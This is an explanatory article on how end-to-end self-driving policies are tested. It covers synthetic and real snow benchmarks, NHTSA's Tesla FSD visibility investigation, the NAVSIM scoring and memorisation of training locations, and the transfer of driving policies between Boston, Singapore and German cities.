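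Fang and colleagues also combined blurred images with errors in the car's measured position and heading. UniAD's path error then rose to 1.68 metres, more than in snow. The simulated errors came from satellite positioning rather than wheel slip, but slip can also distort a car's estimate of its own motion, so low grip may hurt planning even when the cameras work.

In *GraphWorld* (2026), a newer policy had average collision rates of 0.17% in synthetic snow, 0.16% in rain and 0.17% in fog, also in an open-loop test on nuScenes images. The difference of 0.01 percentage points is too small to interpret, because it amounts to less than one of the about 6,000 annotated moments in the part of nuScenes normally used for such tests. The results also can't be compared directly with those of Fang and colleagues, because the severity levels and scoring may differ.

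"Snow" can mean different things in such benchmarks. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for driving models that process both images and language, uses severity levels 1, 3 and 5 from an image library for the cameras. For lidar, it simulates snowfall rates, the highest about 36 times the lowest. Only the lidar settings correspond to a physical quantity, so "hard" snow for the camera and for the lidar may not represent the same storm.

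Synthetic snowflakes mainly test one of the three problems, the loss of image quality. The road still has its markings, there are no ruts or snowbanks, and the recorded cars drive at dry-road speeds. An open-loop test can also penalise a policy for slowing down appropriately. If the policy responds to the snow by braking at 1 m/s², its planned position after three seconds is 4.5 metres behind the recorded one, which counts as an error.

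The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset of 2020 contains recordings of snowy drives around Waterloo, Ontario, and the Boreas dataset of 2022 covers repeated drives along one Toronto route over a full year, including winter. Researchers built both mainly to test object detection and positioning. They include real snowbanks and dirty lenses, but a recording can't show whether a policy's braking would have made the car slide. Finding that out requires a closed-loop test on a track or in a simulator with a realistic tyre model.

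### Warnings and the US investigation

Suppose a car with a supervised system drives at 80 km/h into thickening snow. At first the cameras clearly show the lane markings and the car ahead. Then the markings disappear, and the policy follows the ruts and the tail lights. As visibility falls further, the tail lights fade too. At some point the system should slow down, warn the driver and, if necessary, hand over control. To do so, it has to detect that its images have become unreliable, which is difficult because an empty white image can also mean an empty road.

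A completely blocked camera is the easy case. According to *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* in Tesla's Japanese manual, the car then displays a message and the driving features may become unavailable. Motor1's *'The Entire Windshield is Blocked and Blinded'* describes a Cybertruck driver who got the message "Multiple cameras blocked or blinded" in a snowstorm and remarked that his entire windscreen was blocked too. It is unclear from the article whether he was using FSD Supervised, but his remark points to a weakness of such warnings, which may appear when the driver can't see much either.

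NHTSA is investigating how well Tesla's system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. It opened the case in October 2024 after four reported crashes and had identified nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) concluded that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. In each of the additional crashes NHTSA reviewed in similar conditions, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is particularly good at detecting and tracking vehicles, but Tesla began to phase it out in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect degraded images.

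Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to that software the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA that gaps in its data prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

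On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. In July it sent Tesla a 24-point list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

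NHTSA names glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions of concern and doesn't mention snow. The case is relevant because falling snow reduces contrast in the same way as fog, and the driver depends on the same kind of warning. The case provides no crash rate for snow or for poor visibility in general. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not show how many miles were driven in fog or snow.

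Making warnings more sensitive to poor visibility also produces more false alarms. If visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of a thousand, and a detector raises an alert in 95% of those minutes and in 1% of the others, it will give 95 justified alerts and 999 false ones in 100,000 minutes. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them. If engineers raise the threshold to avoid this, some alerts for real cases will come too late or not at all. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons, for counts of false alarms and missed cases, and for the times between the first loss of visibility, the alert and the system switching off.

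### Handover in poor visibility

Handing control to the driver works well if ice covers one camera lens but the windscreen is clear. In a whiteout, the driver can't see the road either. With 40 metres of visibility on level snow, the stopping calculation used for Alpine bends gives a maximum safe speed of 42 km/h if the system brakes after half a second, and 33 km/h if the driver has to brake and needs two seconds to react. A supervised car should therefore slow down more than the system alone would need to, and it should do so before any alert.

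Drivers who supervise with their hands off the wheel, as Dutch rules allow, may also fail to notice when it suddenly feels light on ice, which they would feel if they were steering. They can then take over without knowing how slippery the road is.

Taking over from the system can destabilise the car. According to Tesla's support page, drivers can switch FSD Supervised off by pressing the brake, steering, or using the scroll wheel or gear stalk, depending on the model. A startled driver will probably brake or steer sharply, which can make the car skid on ice. Using the scroll wheel is gentler, but an electric car may start slowing through its motor as soon as the system disengages, unless the driver is already pressing the accelerator.

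A driver does best to take over early, while the road is still visible, then slow down gradually and leave the road at a safe place. Stopping in the lane is dangerous because the drivers behind can't see either. The maker's advice on when to use the system is therefore important. In the Dutch version of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla warns that the system may choose a speed that doesn't suit snow or ice, and tells the driver to take control immediately if necessary. The page of the same name in the American Model S manual includes snow in its warning about visibility but has no such line about speed. Neither page tells drivers not to use the system in snow or gives a visibility below which they should switch it off.

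Tesla is stricter about its simpler Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. In the Japanese manual, it tells drivers not to use the feature on icy or slippery roads, because it doesn't adapt its speed to the conditions. FSD Supervised may well adapt better, since a driving policy can learn to slow down on snow-covered roads, but Tesla admits in the Dutch manual's warning that it doesn't always slow down.

Tesla is less cautious in its publicity. In one of the posts that NHTSA quotes in its letter, Tesla replied to a video of a drive in a whiteout by writing that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". The agency has asked Tesla whether the claim matches what the system can do in testing, and whether it implies more automation than the car has.

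## How generalisation to new places is measured

To measure how well a driving policy generalises to new places, researchers need a meaningful score and test locations that aren't in the training data. They mostly use recorded drives, so they can test every policy on the same scenes. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has a more sensible score than older tests, but about nine in ten of its test scenes are on stretches of road that also appear in its training data.

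### Scoring a planned path

Older tests measure how far the planned path is from the one the human drove, so a policy loses points for giving a parked van more room than the human did. *NAVSIM* (2024) proposed scoring what would happen if the car followed the plan. The policy receives one recorded moment (camera images, lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a direction such as "left") and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy gets no new images during the four seconds, so this is still an open-loop test.

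The result is the PDM Score, or PDMS, named after the rule-based planner that first used it:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC | Collisions for which the car is at fault | 0 if it hits a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC | Whether the car stays on the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress, as a share of what a safe plan could achieve | 0 to 1 |
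| TTC | Whether the car always keeps a minimum time to collision | 0 or 1 |
| C | Whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within comfortable limits | 0 or 1 |

Suppose a policy plans a right turn that covers 80% of the achievable distance, smoothly and with good margins. Its score is (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the car passes too close to a cyclist, TTC becomes 0 and the score falls to 0.50. If it knocks over a traffic cone instead, the score is half of 0.92, or 0.46. If one corner of the car crosses the edge of the road, the score is 0 regardless of the other terms.

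NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a comfortable ride can't compensate for a crash. But they also make the score change abruptly. A plan that crosses the edge of the drivable area by 5 centimetres gets the same zero as one that leads into a wall.

Researchers average the scores over all scenes and usually multiply by 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against calculating this average from the averages of the separate terms. If one plan hits a cyclist and leaves the road, and another is perfect, their average score is 50. Multiplying the averages of the collision and off-road gates would give at most 25.

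Scores also depend on which scenes a benchmark includes. Human drivers spend much of their time waiting or going straight ahead, so a car that keeps its speed and direction scores 79 on NAVSIM's unfiltered recordings, against 91 for the human drivers. NAVSIM leaves out scenes in which such a car scores above 80, and scenes in which the human scores below 80, which often results from labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the car that keeps its speed and direction scores 22 and the human drivers score 95. The benchmark has about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

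PDMS has no term for the speed limit, so a car doing 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone could get full marks. PDMS would therefore not detect the fault that Johanna.be's testers found in Brussels. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) sets out the extended score of NAVSIM's second version, which adds terms such as driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping, but none for speed limits. NAVSIM also supplies at most 1.5 seconds of past images, so a policy can't use a zone sign that the car passed a minute earlier.

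### High scores without current images

A high PDMS doesn't prove that a policy responds to traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested this in *Driving on Memory* using DrivoR, a camera-based policy from *Driving on Registers* (2026) that generates several candidate paths and picks the one with the best predicted scores. They replaced its current images with stored image features from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. DrivoR then had information about the road layout, and perhaps about how busy the place usually is, but none about the cars and pedestrians currently there or the state of the traffic lights.

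With memories but no current images, the policy still scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with current images and 72.9 with neither. This is partly because the policy also receives the car's own motion as an input. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the policy only has to continue braking for four seconds. It also drove more cautiously, which avoids many conflicts in such a short time.

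Using memories instead of current images worked much less well in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator where every route starts with the car standing still. DrivoR completed 30.5% of the routes successfully with current images and 9.5% with memories. NAVSIM scores are therefore better evidence of how well a system follows the road than of how well it deals with traffic.

### Streets that training cars had already driven

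In that experiment, the researchers supplied the memories during the test. A policy may also have stored information about places in its parameters during training, in which case it doesn't need supplied memories.

The cars that recorded NAVSIM's scenes drove many streets repeatedly. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Removing those scenes would have left very few to test on, so they divided each of the four cities into areas and assigned every area to training, validation or testing. This reduced the overlap to 0.2%.

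Each policy has two versions, one trained on the original split and one on the geographic split. Comparing their scores, each on its own test set, would be misleading because the test sets differ. Las Vegas, for example, supplies 34% of the original test scenes and 56% of the new ones. In that comparison, DiffusionDrive scored only 2.1 points lower on the geographic split, and a policy without any sensors scored 2.3 points higher.

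Poh and colleagues therefore also scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which either version had trained on. The version from the original split had often trained on other drives through the same places, and the version from the geographic split had not:

| Policy | Original split | Geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
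| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion, so it can't recognise a place. Its loss of 1.5 points roughly measures the effect of the different mix of training scenes alone. The other three policies lost two to four times as much.

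Nearly all of the loss occurred where a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. Elsewhere the two versions did about equally well, so training on the original split had not made the policies drive better in general. For DiffusionDrive, training on another drive through the same place added roughly seven points, about as much as training on the test scene itself.

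The last column is less certain than the others. It covers 1,172 scenes, 739 of them in Singapore, and LTF's negative value comes from about ten drives by one vehicle there. But the pattern also appears within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh separately, though DrivoR's difference in Boston is too small to distinguish from chance. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each split from different random starting values, and the loss appeared in every pairing. They trained DrivoR only once per split.

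Most of the drop in score comes from more plans scoring zero. The share of scenes with a zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, while the average of the remaining scenes fell by at most 1.4 points. In one scene on a narrow Pittsburgh road, DiffusionDrive and LTF scored 98 when trained on drives through that place. Without those drives, they planned a path a few decimetres further left, which crossed the edge of the road and scored zero. Giving a zero for crossing the edge exaggerates such an error on a wide street, but not in a narrow old town.

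DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings, which gives more direct evidence of memorisation. About 65% of the mapped area is hidden, either outside the camera images or behind something. The usual measure of a map's accuracy is the area that the predicted and real roads share, divided by the area that either covers. DiffusionDrive trained on the original split scored 0.66 on visible ground and 0.65 on hidden ground, while the version trained on the geographic split scored 0.54 and 0.48. Both versions use only input from the current moment, so the first version's extra information about hidden roads must come from training. DiffusionDrive lost almost exactly as much performance on the geographic split when the researchers trained it without the map task, which means that it memorises places even when it isn't trained to draw them.

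The policies ranked in the same order on the new split, but the gaps between their scores changed. DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3 points, while DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2. Small differences on NAVSIM's leaderboard may therefore partly reflect how much each policy benefits from familiar places.

Memorising streets is useful in a car that drives the same roads every day, but a score on memorised streets is weak evidence of how the car would drive in a new town. Tesla has said that it did not train on the specific routes it used for tests in Munich and other cities. That statement is much weaker if Tesla excluded only recordings of the complete routes, rather than every drive along those streets, because other training drives could then have covered the same junctions.

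### The disagreement over Pittsburgh

Löwens and colleagues had instead concluded that memorised places were unlikely to be the main reason for high scores. DrivoR's score on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM's second version rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7 on the extended scale, after they removed Pittsburgh from its training data. They also removed two simulated towns from the training data for Bench2Drive, and the success rate in those towns rose from 24.1% to 27.7%.

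Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with DiffusionDrive and LTF, this time on the recorded scenes of the original benchmark. Without Pittsburgh in the training data, DiffusionDrive's score in that city fell from 85.8 to 75.0, LTF's fell from 79.4 to 68.8, and Ego-MLP's fell by 3.3 points. In the other cities, all three models' scores changed by less than one point.

The test images probably account for much of the difference. Both versions of NAVSIM start the policy from a recorded scene, but the second then renders the surroundings from positions away from the recorded path, and the policy has to plan again from there. A memorised path helps most where the training cars drove, and in the experiment with the geographic split the advantage was largest within 2 metres of a training drive. Rendered images also contain small flaws, which could make a place harder to recognise.

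One result supports this explanation. When Poh and colleagues used only the recorded scenes of the second version, removing Pittsburgh lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 19 points and LTF's by 16 on the extended scale. So familiarity with a place does raise scores on the recorded part of that benchmark, at least for these two policies. Nobody has reported the recorded and rendered parts separately for DrivoR.

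The two experiments differ in other ways too:

- DrivoR may memorise less than DiffusionDrive, though it isn't immune. With the geographic split, it lost 9.1 points at Pittsburgh places where a training drive had passed.
- Other vehicles reacted to the car in the test by Löwens and colleagues but followed their recorded paths in the repetition.
- Löwens and colleagues kept about 80% of the training scenes after removing Pittsburgh, whereas Poh and colleagues kept 91%, so they may not have removed the same ones.
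- The second version has only 174 recorded Pittsburgh scenes, from 19 drives, so a rise of 3.7 points could be chance.

The evidence for memorisation in recorded scenes is already strong. It includes a comparison on identical scenes, a policy that can't recognise places, and a loss that disappears where no training car had been. It is still unclear whether memorised places also help once the car leaves the recorded path. The Bench2Drive result suggests they may not help much, although simulated towns are simpler and more alike than real ones. Researchers could settle the question by training DrivoR several times with and without Pittsburgh and reporting the recorded and rendered scenes separately.

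It is also unclear whether a new city is harder than a new district of a familiar one. With the geographic split, which kept other Pittsburgh streets in training, DiffusionDrive lost 16.1 points at Pittsburgh places that the original training cars had visited. It lost less when the researchers removed the whole city from training. LTF lost more with the whole city removed (10.6 points) than with the geographic split (7.7 points). The two tests did not use the same scenes, so neither comparison is conclusive.

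### Removing a pedestrian from the image

Researchers can also test directly whether something in the scene affects the plan by removing it. Yang and colleagues, who found that three of six policies planned to drive faster when given night-style images, also erased pedestrians from recorded images and filled in the background. If the plan stays the same, the pedestrian did not influence it. A separate detection network found the pedestrian in all of the original images, 8.5% of the erased ones and 89.9% of the darkened ones, so the erasing mostly worked and the darkening usually left the pedestrian recognisable.

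If *X*(*t*) is the planned position with the pedestrian in the image and *X*′(*t*) the position without, the effect of the pedestrian is

*F* = average of |*X*(*t*) − *X*′(*t*)| over the next 2.5 seconds

A large *F* could also mean that the plan moved towards the pedestrian, so Yang and colleagues counted a response as real avoidance only if *F* was at least 0.5 metres and the average clearance to the pedestrian grew by at least 0.5 metres. Where they had a darkened image for comparison, the pedestrian also had to move the plan more than the darkness did.

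The threshold for *F* is low. Braking harder by *a* leaves the car *at*²/2 further back after *t* seconds, which averages *aT*²/6 over a plan of length *T*. With *T* = 2.5 seconds, braking only 0.5 m/s² harder is enough to reach an average of half a metre.

The main test used 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian close to the car's path. The recording car was stationary in most of them, so staying put was usually the right plan. To create cases that required a reaction, the researchers also ran the policies with the car's speed set to 4 or 8 m/s (14 or 29 km/h). Three speeds and six policies gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian in the image came within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path. Only 15 of those (1.9%) showed real avoidance when the pedestrian was in the image. The median change in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for every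 policy.

Policies that rarely hit the pedestrian mostly did so by planning short paths. In a related test on images from nuScenes, DiffusionDrive planned to cover half the distance that the human did, while AutoVLA, a policy built on a vision-language model, covered about the same distance as the human. At 8 m/s, they had these collision rates:

| Policy | Pedestrian in the image | Pedestrian erased |
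|---|---:|---:|
| DiffusionDrive | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| AutoVLA | 32.1% | 29.8% |

Seeing the pedestrian made little difference to either. DiffusionDrive's lower rate is an advantage as long as it keeps planning short paths, but engineers who retrained it to drive less timidly could lose that advantage without noticing.

An overall score can hide a policy's weaker results in some types of scene. On the extended NAVSIM scale, AutoVLA ranked first of the six policies across 783 Singapore scenes, but fifth on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian nearby.

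### Which findings carried over to Singapore

Yang and colleagues also examined whether a check in one city predicts behaviour in another. They tested the policies on 88 nuScenes images from Boston and wrote down seven predictions before analysing 148 images from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Five policies took part in this comparison, and four of the predictions held:

- Darkening the image changed every policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian did.
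- The order of the policies by planned distance stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
- Their order by how steady the plan was when the pedestrian required no reaction also carried over, but only just. The rank correlation was 0.60, exactly the minimum that the researchers had set.
- SimLingo, a policy trained in simulation, again collided most often, whether or not the pedestrian was in the image.

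The researchers predicted that more than 70% of the exact values would stay within the range estimated in Boston, but only 60% did. They also predicted that every policy's response to danger would stay below a fixed level, but the margins of error for two policies crossed it. The remaining failed prediction concerned a secondary measure, which they have since dropped.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, tests on American roads could help predict which of two policies would be more cautious in a European town, but not how often either would fail there. The evidence is thin because it covers only five policies and two cities, and the images come from one dataset recorded with the same type of sensors.

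The 1.9% isn't a collision rate either, because each policy planned only once, whereas a car on the road replans several times a second and may brake half a second later. The artificial speeds are also a problem, because the images came from a car that was usually stationary, while the policies were told it was moving. AutoVLA also takes several earlier images, which would contradict the stated speed. At the recorded speeds, however, the result was much the same, with one real avoidance in the 53 cases that needed a reaction.

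On a scale from −1 to 1 for how much a response to the pedestrian improves safety, the human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57 and the six policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The policies are research models. Nobody outside Tesla can feed edited images to its network, but testers could run a physical version on a closed road by driving the same stretch repeatedly with and without a dummy at the kerb.

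### From American to European roads

NAVSIM and nuScenes contain no European streets. *TerraZero* (2026) and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) transfer driving policies between cities, but these are also mainly American cities and Singapore.

Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, come closest to a test of the move to Europe. Their dataset, KITScenes Multimodal, contains 11.8 hours of driving in Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen. They ran seven published policies on 483 samples from these German cities without any further training. The policies had learned from nuScenes, from NAVSIM, or from nuPlan, the larger collection from which NAVSIM comes. Some of the results, for plans three seconds long, were:

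| Policy | Training data | Average path error | Stayed in permitted lanes | Avoided collisions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UniAD | nuScenes | 2.32 m | 61.1% | 89.2% |
| Epona (best version by path error) | nuPlan | 1.83 m | 81.4% | 95.7% |
| LTF | NAVSIM | 0.94 m | 82.0% | 95.7% |
| DiffusionDrive | NAVSIM | 0.87 m | 83.9% | 97.5% |
| Constant speed and direction | none | 1.39 m | 75.2% | 87.8% |
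| Human driver | none | 0 | 91.5% | 100% |

UniAD's error is more than twice the 0.94 metres that Fang and colleagues measured on clear nuScenes images, which suggests that it generalised poorly to the new country. But the cameras, speeds and scenes also changed, and the two groups may have calculated the error differently.

The policies trained on NAVSIM did best, probably mainly because they receive the car's current speed and acceleration directly. A car that just kept its speed and direction had a smaller path error than every policy without those inputs. The ranking therefore reflects the policies' inputs more than how well they handle German streets.

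The lane figures have a similar weakness, as they include no score for a policy trained in Germany. DiffusionDrive left the permitted lanes in 16% of the samples and the human driver in 8.5%. A policy trained in Germany might also have left them in 16%, in which case the streets would be difficult for any policy of this kind and the American training would not be the cause.

Adding that comparison would require care because the 483 samples come partly from a portion of the dataset called "overlap-train-val", which suggests that it shares places with the training scenes. This overlap doesn't matter for policies trained abroad, but it could inflate the score of one trained locally, as NAVSIM's original split does. Schwarzkopf and colleagues have held back their maps of a fourth city, Stuttgart, for future tests, and testing there would avoid the problem.

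KITScenes also lacks labels for moving vehicles and pedestrians, so researchers can't yet calculate PDMS on it. The collision figures compare the plan only with where objects were at the start. Schwarzkopf and colleagues intend to add the labels, which would make a German version of NAVSIM possible, since NAVSIM can in principle use any dataset with sensor data, labelled objects and detailed maps.

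Two larger collections have different gaps. The Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded in Europe, has a single front camera, which rules out many current policies. It also labels only one moment in each scene, so researchers cannot check a plan against moving traffic. NVIDIA's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026) describes 1,727 hours from 25 countries and over 2,500 cities, an average of about 40 minutes per city. That breadth is useful for training, and the recordings cover both the United States and Europe. According to Schwarzkopf and colleagues, however, they lack public labels, so researchers can use them to measure path errors but not collisions or road departures.

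### A sound US-to-Europe test

A sound experiment would train the same policy twice, for the same number of hours and with the same sensors, once on American roads and once on European ones. Both versions would then drive in new towns on both continents. With invented scores, the result might be:

| Trained in | New American towns | New European towns |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 90 | 80 |
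| Europe | 87 | 85 |

The American version scores 90 in American towns and 80 in European ones. The European version scores 85 in Europe, so local training would recover five of the ten lost points, and the other five reflect harder streets. The European version scores 87 in American towns, below the American version. If it had scored higher there too, its advantage in Europe would have come mainly from better training data overall, not from training on European roads.

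Researchers should also run a policy without sensors on the same test, as Poh and colleagues did, and include a term for speed limits in the score. They should report results from scenes where the law differs, such as cycle streets and junctions with priority to the right, separately from results from scenes that are only narrow or crowded.

The number of towns matters more than the number of scenes, because scenes from the same town resemble each other. Suppose the gap between the two versions varies from town to town with a standard deviation of 8 points. To estimate the average gap to within 2 points with 95% confidence, researchers need about (1.96 × 8/2)² ≈ 61 towns. KITScenes has three towns plus Stuttgart. Its maps alone took over 10,000 hours of annotation and review, so labelling time may be the main obstacle to covering more.

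Even then, the test would be open-loop. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which helped record KITScenes, plans a closed-loop test. According to *AutoE2E* (2026), it is testing an open-source end-to-end policy from the Autoware Foundation on the dataset and intends to run the policy in a real car on German inner-city roads. Because the model is published, outsiders could examine it. The institute also plans to train the policy further, using the same car that recorded the dataset, so the drive would count as zero-shot only if the institute tested a version trained without any German data.

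## Moving a system to a new country

Some driving skills carry over to a new country at once, while others need local material such as recorded drives, a lane map or the text of the traffic law. How the policy learned a skill probably affects whether it carries over. Two recent experiments on switching between left-hand and right-hand traffic used very different training and had almost opposite results.

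### Switching sides of the road

Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, researchers trained a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 nine-second scenes from Singapore, eight hours in all, and ran it in a simulation of Boston. In one scene, the policy controlled four cars on a curving road. One drifted into the oncoming lane on the left and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of the scene, three cars had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal.

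The policy failed to reach its goal in 63.3% of the Boston scenes. Only 11.2% of the scenes involved a collision, while in 33.3% the car stayed on the road and hit nothing but ran out of time. A policy that learned in Boston failed in 57.7% of the Singapore scenes, most often by leaving the road. Unfamiliar road layouts probably cause many of these failures, although keeping to the wrong side can also leave a car stuck or push it off the road.

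*TerraZero*, from the software company Applied Intuition, describes a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator with real street maps, without any human driving data. A version trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a version whose training included Singapore. Each score is an average over about 100 scenes, so the difference is meaningless.

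### Why one policy kept to the wrong side

In recordings from Singapore, "keep left" and "follow the direction of the lane" describe the drivers equally well. A system trained to imitate those drivers can learn either rule, but "keep left" fails in Boston, where traffic keeps right. Similarly, a system trained in America can learn to identify oncoming traffic by the yellow centre line, which fails in countries that mark the centre line differently.

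TerraZero's policy loses reward whenever it drives against the direction of its lane, which the simulator takes from the map. Cars start in random lanes and head for random goals, so their position on the road is a less reliable guide to the correct direction than the lane itself. The policy probably learned to follow the lane, which works whether traffic drives on the left or the right.

Both policies receive the positions of nearby lanes and vehicles, so a lack of map information is unlikely to explain the failure in Boston. Trial and error alone doesn't explain TerraZero's success either. In the Boston–Singapore study, one policy imitated Boston drivers and then practised on Boston's streets. It did better in Singapore than a policy trained only by imitation, but much worse than one that practised on Singapore's own map. The policy that practised in Boston had only one city to practise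 in, no penalty for driving against the lane, and a training term that held it close to the habits of Boston drivers. TerraZero's policy practised in several cities and had no such term. Nobody has changed these things one at a time to find out which matters most.

The realism score also hides failures. Researchers simulate each scene 32 times and calculate how well the spread of simulated movements matches what human drivers did, including their speeds, their distances from other road users and their positions on the road. The first study's results in Singapore show how forgiving this is:

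| Policy | Realism | Reached its goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random actions | 0.407 | 4.3% |
| Constant velocity | 0.615 | 19.5% |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 0.680 | 42.3% |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 0.701 | 55.5% |
| Boston policy after practice on Singapore's map | 0.757–0.770 | 87.3–94.3% |
| Recorded human drives, converted to the policy's steps | 0.806 | 88.3% |

A policy that failed more often than it succeeded still had a realism score of 0.680, so similar realism scores in two cities don't guarantee similar driving. TerraZero's 0.747 isn't comparable with the scores in this table because the two studies chose scenes differently.

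TerraZero's safety score is better evidence. It is the lowest of four scores, for at-fault collisions, staying on the road, direction of travel and time to collision, so good results on the other three can't compensate for driving on the wrong side of the road. The safety score also hardly depended on where the policy had trained. But the other cars replayed their recorded movements, so they did not react to the car being tested.

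In both experiments, the simulator gave the policy the exact positions of lanes and vehicles instead of camera images. TerraZero's results suggest that switching to the other side of the road need not be a serious problem for a policy that knows which way each lane runs. A camera-based system must first work out the direction of each lane from unfamiliar markings and signs.

### From Boston to Singapore with cameras

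Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive, a camera-based end-to-end policy, only on the Boston part of nuScenes. They then tested it on recorded scenes from three districts of Singapore, with and without their method for adapting the policy during the drive:

| Test area | Path error | Error with adaptation | Collisions | Collisions with adaptation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
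| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The policy's path error was between 74% and 116% higher in Singapore than in Boston, and adaptation recovered 10% to 36% of the increase. These figures don't compare the policy with one trained in Singapore, so some of the increase may be because the Singapore districts are harder to drive in. Holland Village and Queenstown were equally new to the policy, yet its collision rate was five times as high in Holland Village.

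The missing comparison appears in another study. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, moved a small version of SparseDrive in both directions and also trained it further on drives from the new city. RoCA is their own method, which they tested with and without local data:

| Version | Boston to Singapore: path error | Collisions | Singapore to Boston: path error | Collisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
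| No local data | 0.904 m | 0.174% | 1.014 m | 0.241% |
| Ordinary training on local drives | 0.544 m | 0.114% | 0.671 m | 0.122% |
| RoCA, no local data | 0.791 m | 0.154% | 0.886 m | 0.156% |
| RoCA, local images only | 0.711 m | 0.132% | 0.688 m | 0.115% |
| RoCA, local drives | 0.492 m | 0.096% | 0.511 m | 0.104% |

Ordinary training on drives in Singapore removed 40% of the policy's path error there. The streets were the same before and after training, so at least that much of the error came from what the policy had not learned.

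SparseDrive's error without local data is 0.904 metres in this study but at least 1.06 metres in each of Fang and colleagues' districts. The two groups trained their own copies, and Yasarla and colleagues used a standardized scoring procedure because earlier studies handled invalid frames and other details differently. Scoring can greatly change the reported error. Fang and colleagues report an error of 1.13 metres for SparseDrive on clear images when they count only the end points of its one-, two- and three-second plans, but about 0.6 metres in their other tests. Neither paper explains the gap between the two studies, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

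### Fine-tuning on local drives

Engineers usually adapt a system to a new country by fine-tuning it. They start with the parameters learned in the home country and continue the same training with clips from the new country. The network already recognises cars and kerbs, so it needs much less data than one trained from scratch.

The benefit of local data varies between policies. Fine-tuning VAD, another camera-based policy, on Singapore drives reduced its path error by only 4%, from 1.245 to 1.193 metres, but reduced collisions by 39%. Measuring only the path error would have missed most of the benefit.

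Fine-tuning can also degrade what the policy learned before. If all the new clips show left-hand traffic, the policy may lose its ability to keep right. Developers can mix in clips from the home country, but the policy may then average the two countries' rules where they differ, as in the red-light example.

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues introduced AnyD, a driving policy that receives the region as an input. It learns a separate list of numbers for each of 11 regions and uses that list to calculate 512 weights, which strengthen or weaken different features of the camera image before the policy plans its path. All regions share the rest of the network, so training on a clip from Boston can still improve driving in Singapore.

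This design does not cover a twelfth region, because training has not set any numbers for it. Until developers have local clips, they can use the label of a similar region. A car in Belgium could use the Dutch label, for example, but that label would not help it treat Belgian cycle streets differently from Dutch ones.

Zhu and colleagues also trained AnyD without pooling the recordings. They trained the network at each location on that location's drives and sent only the resulting changes to the common model. To their surprise, this worked better than training on the pooled recordings. This method could be useful where privacy rules restrict sending video across borders.

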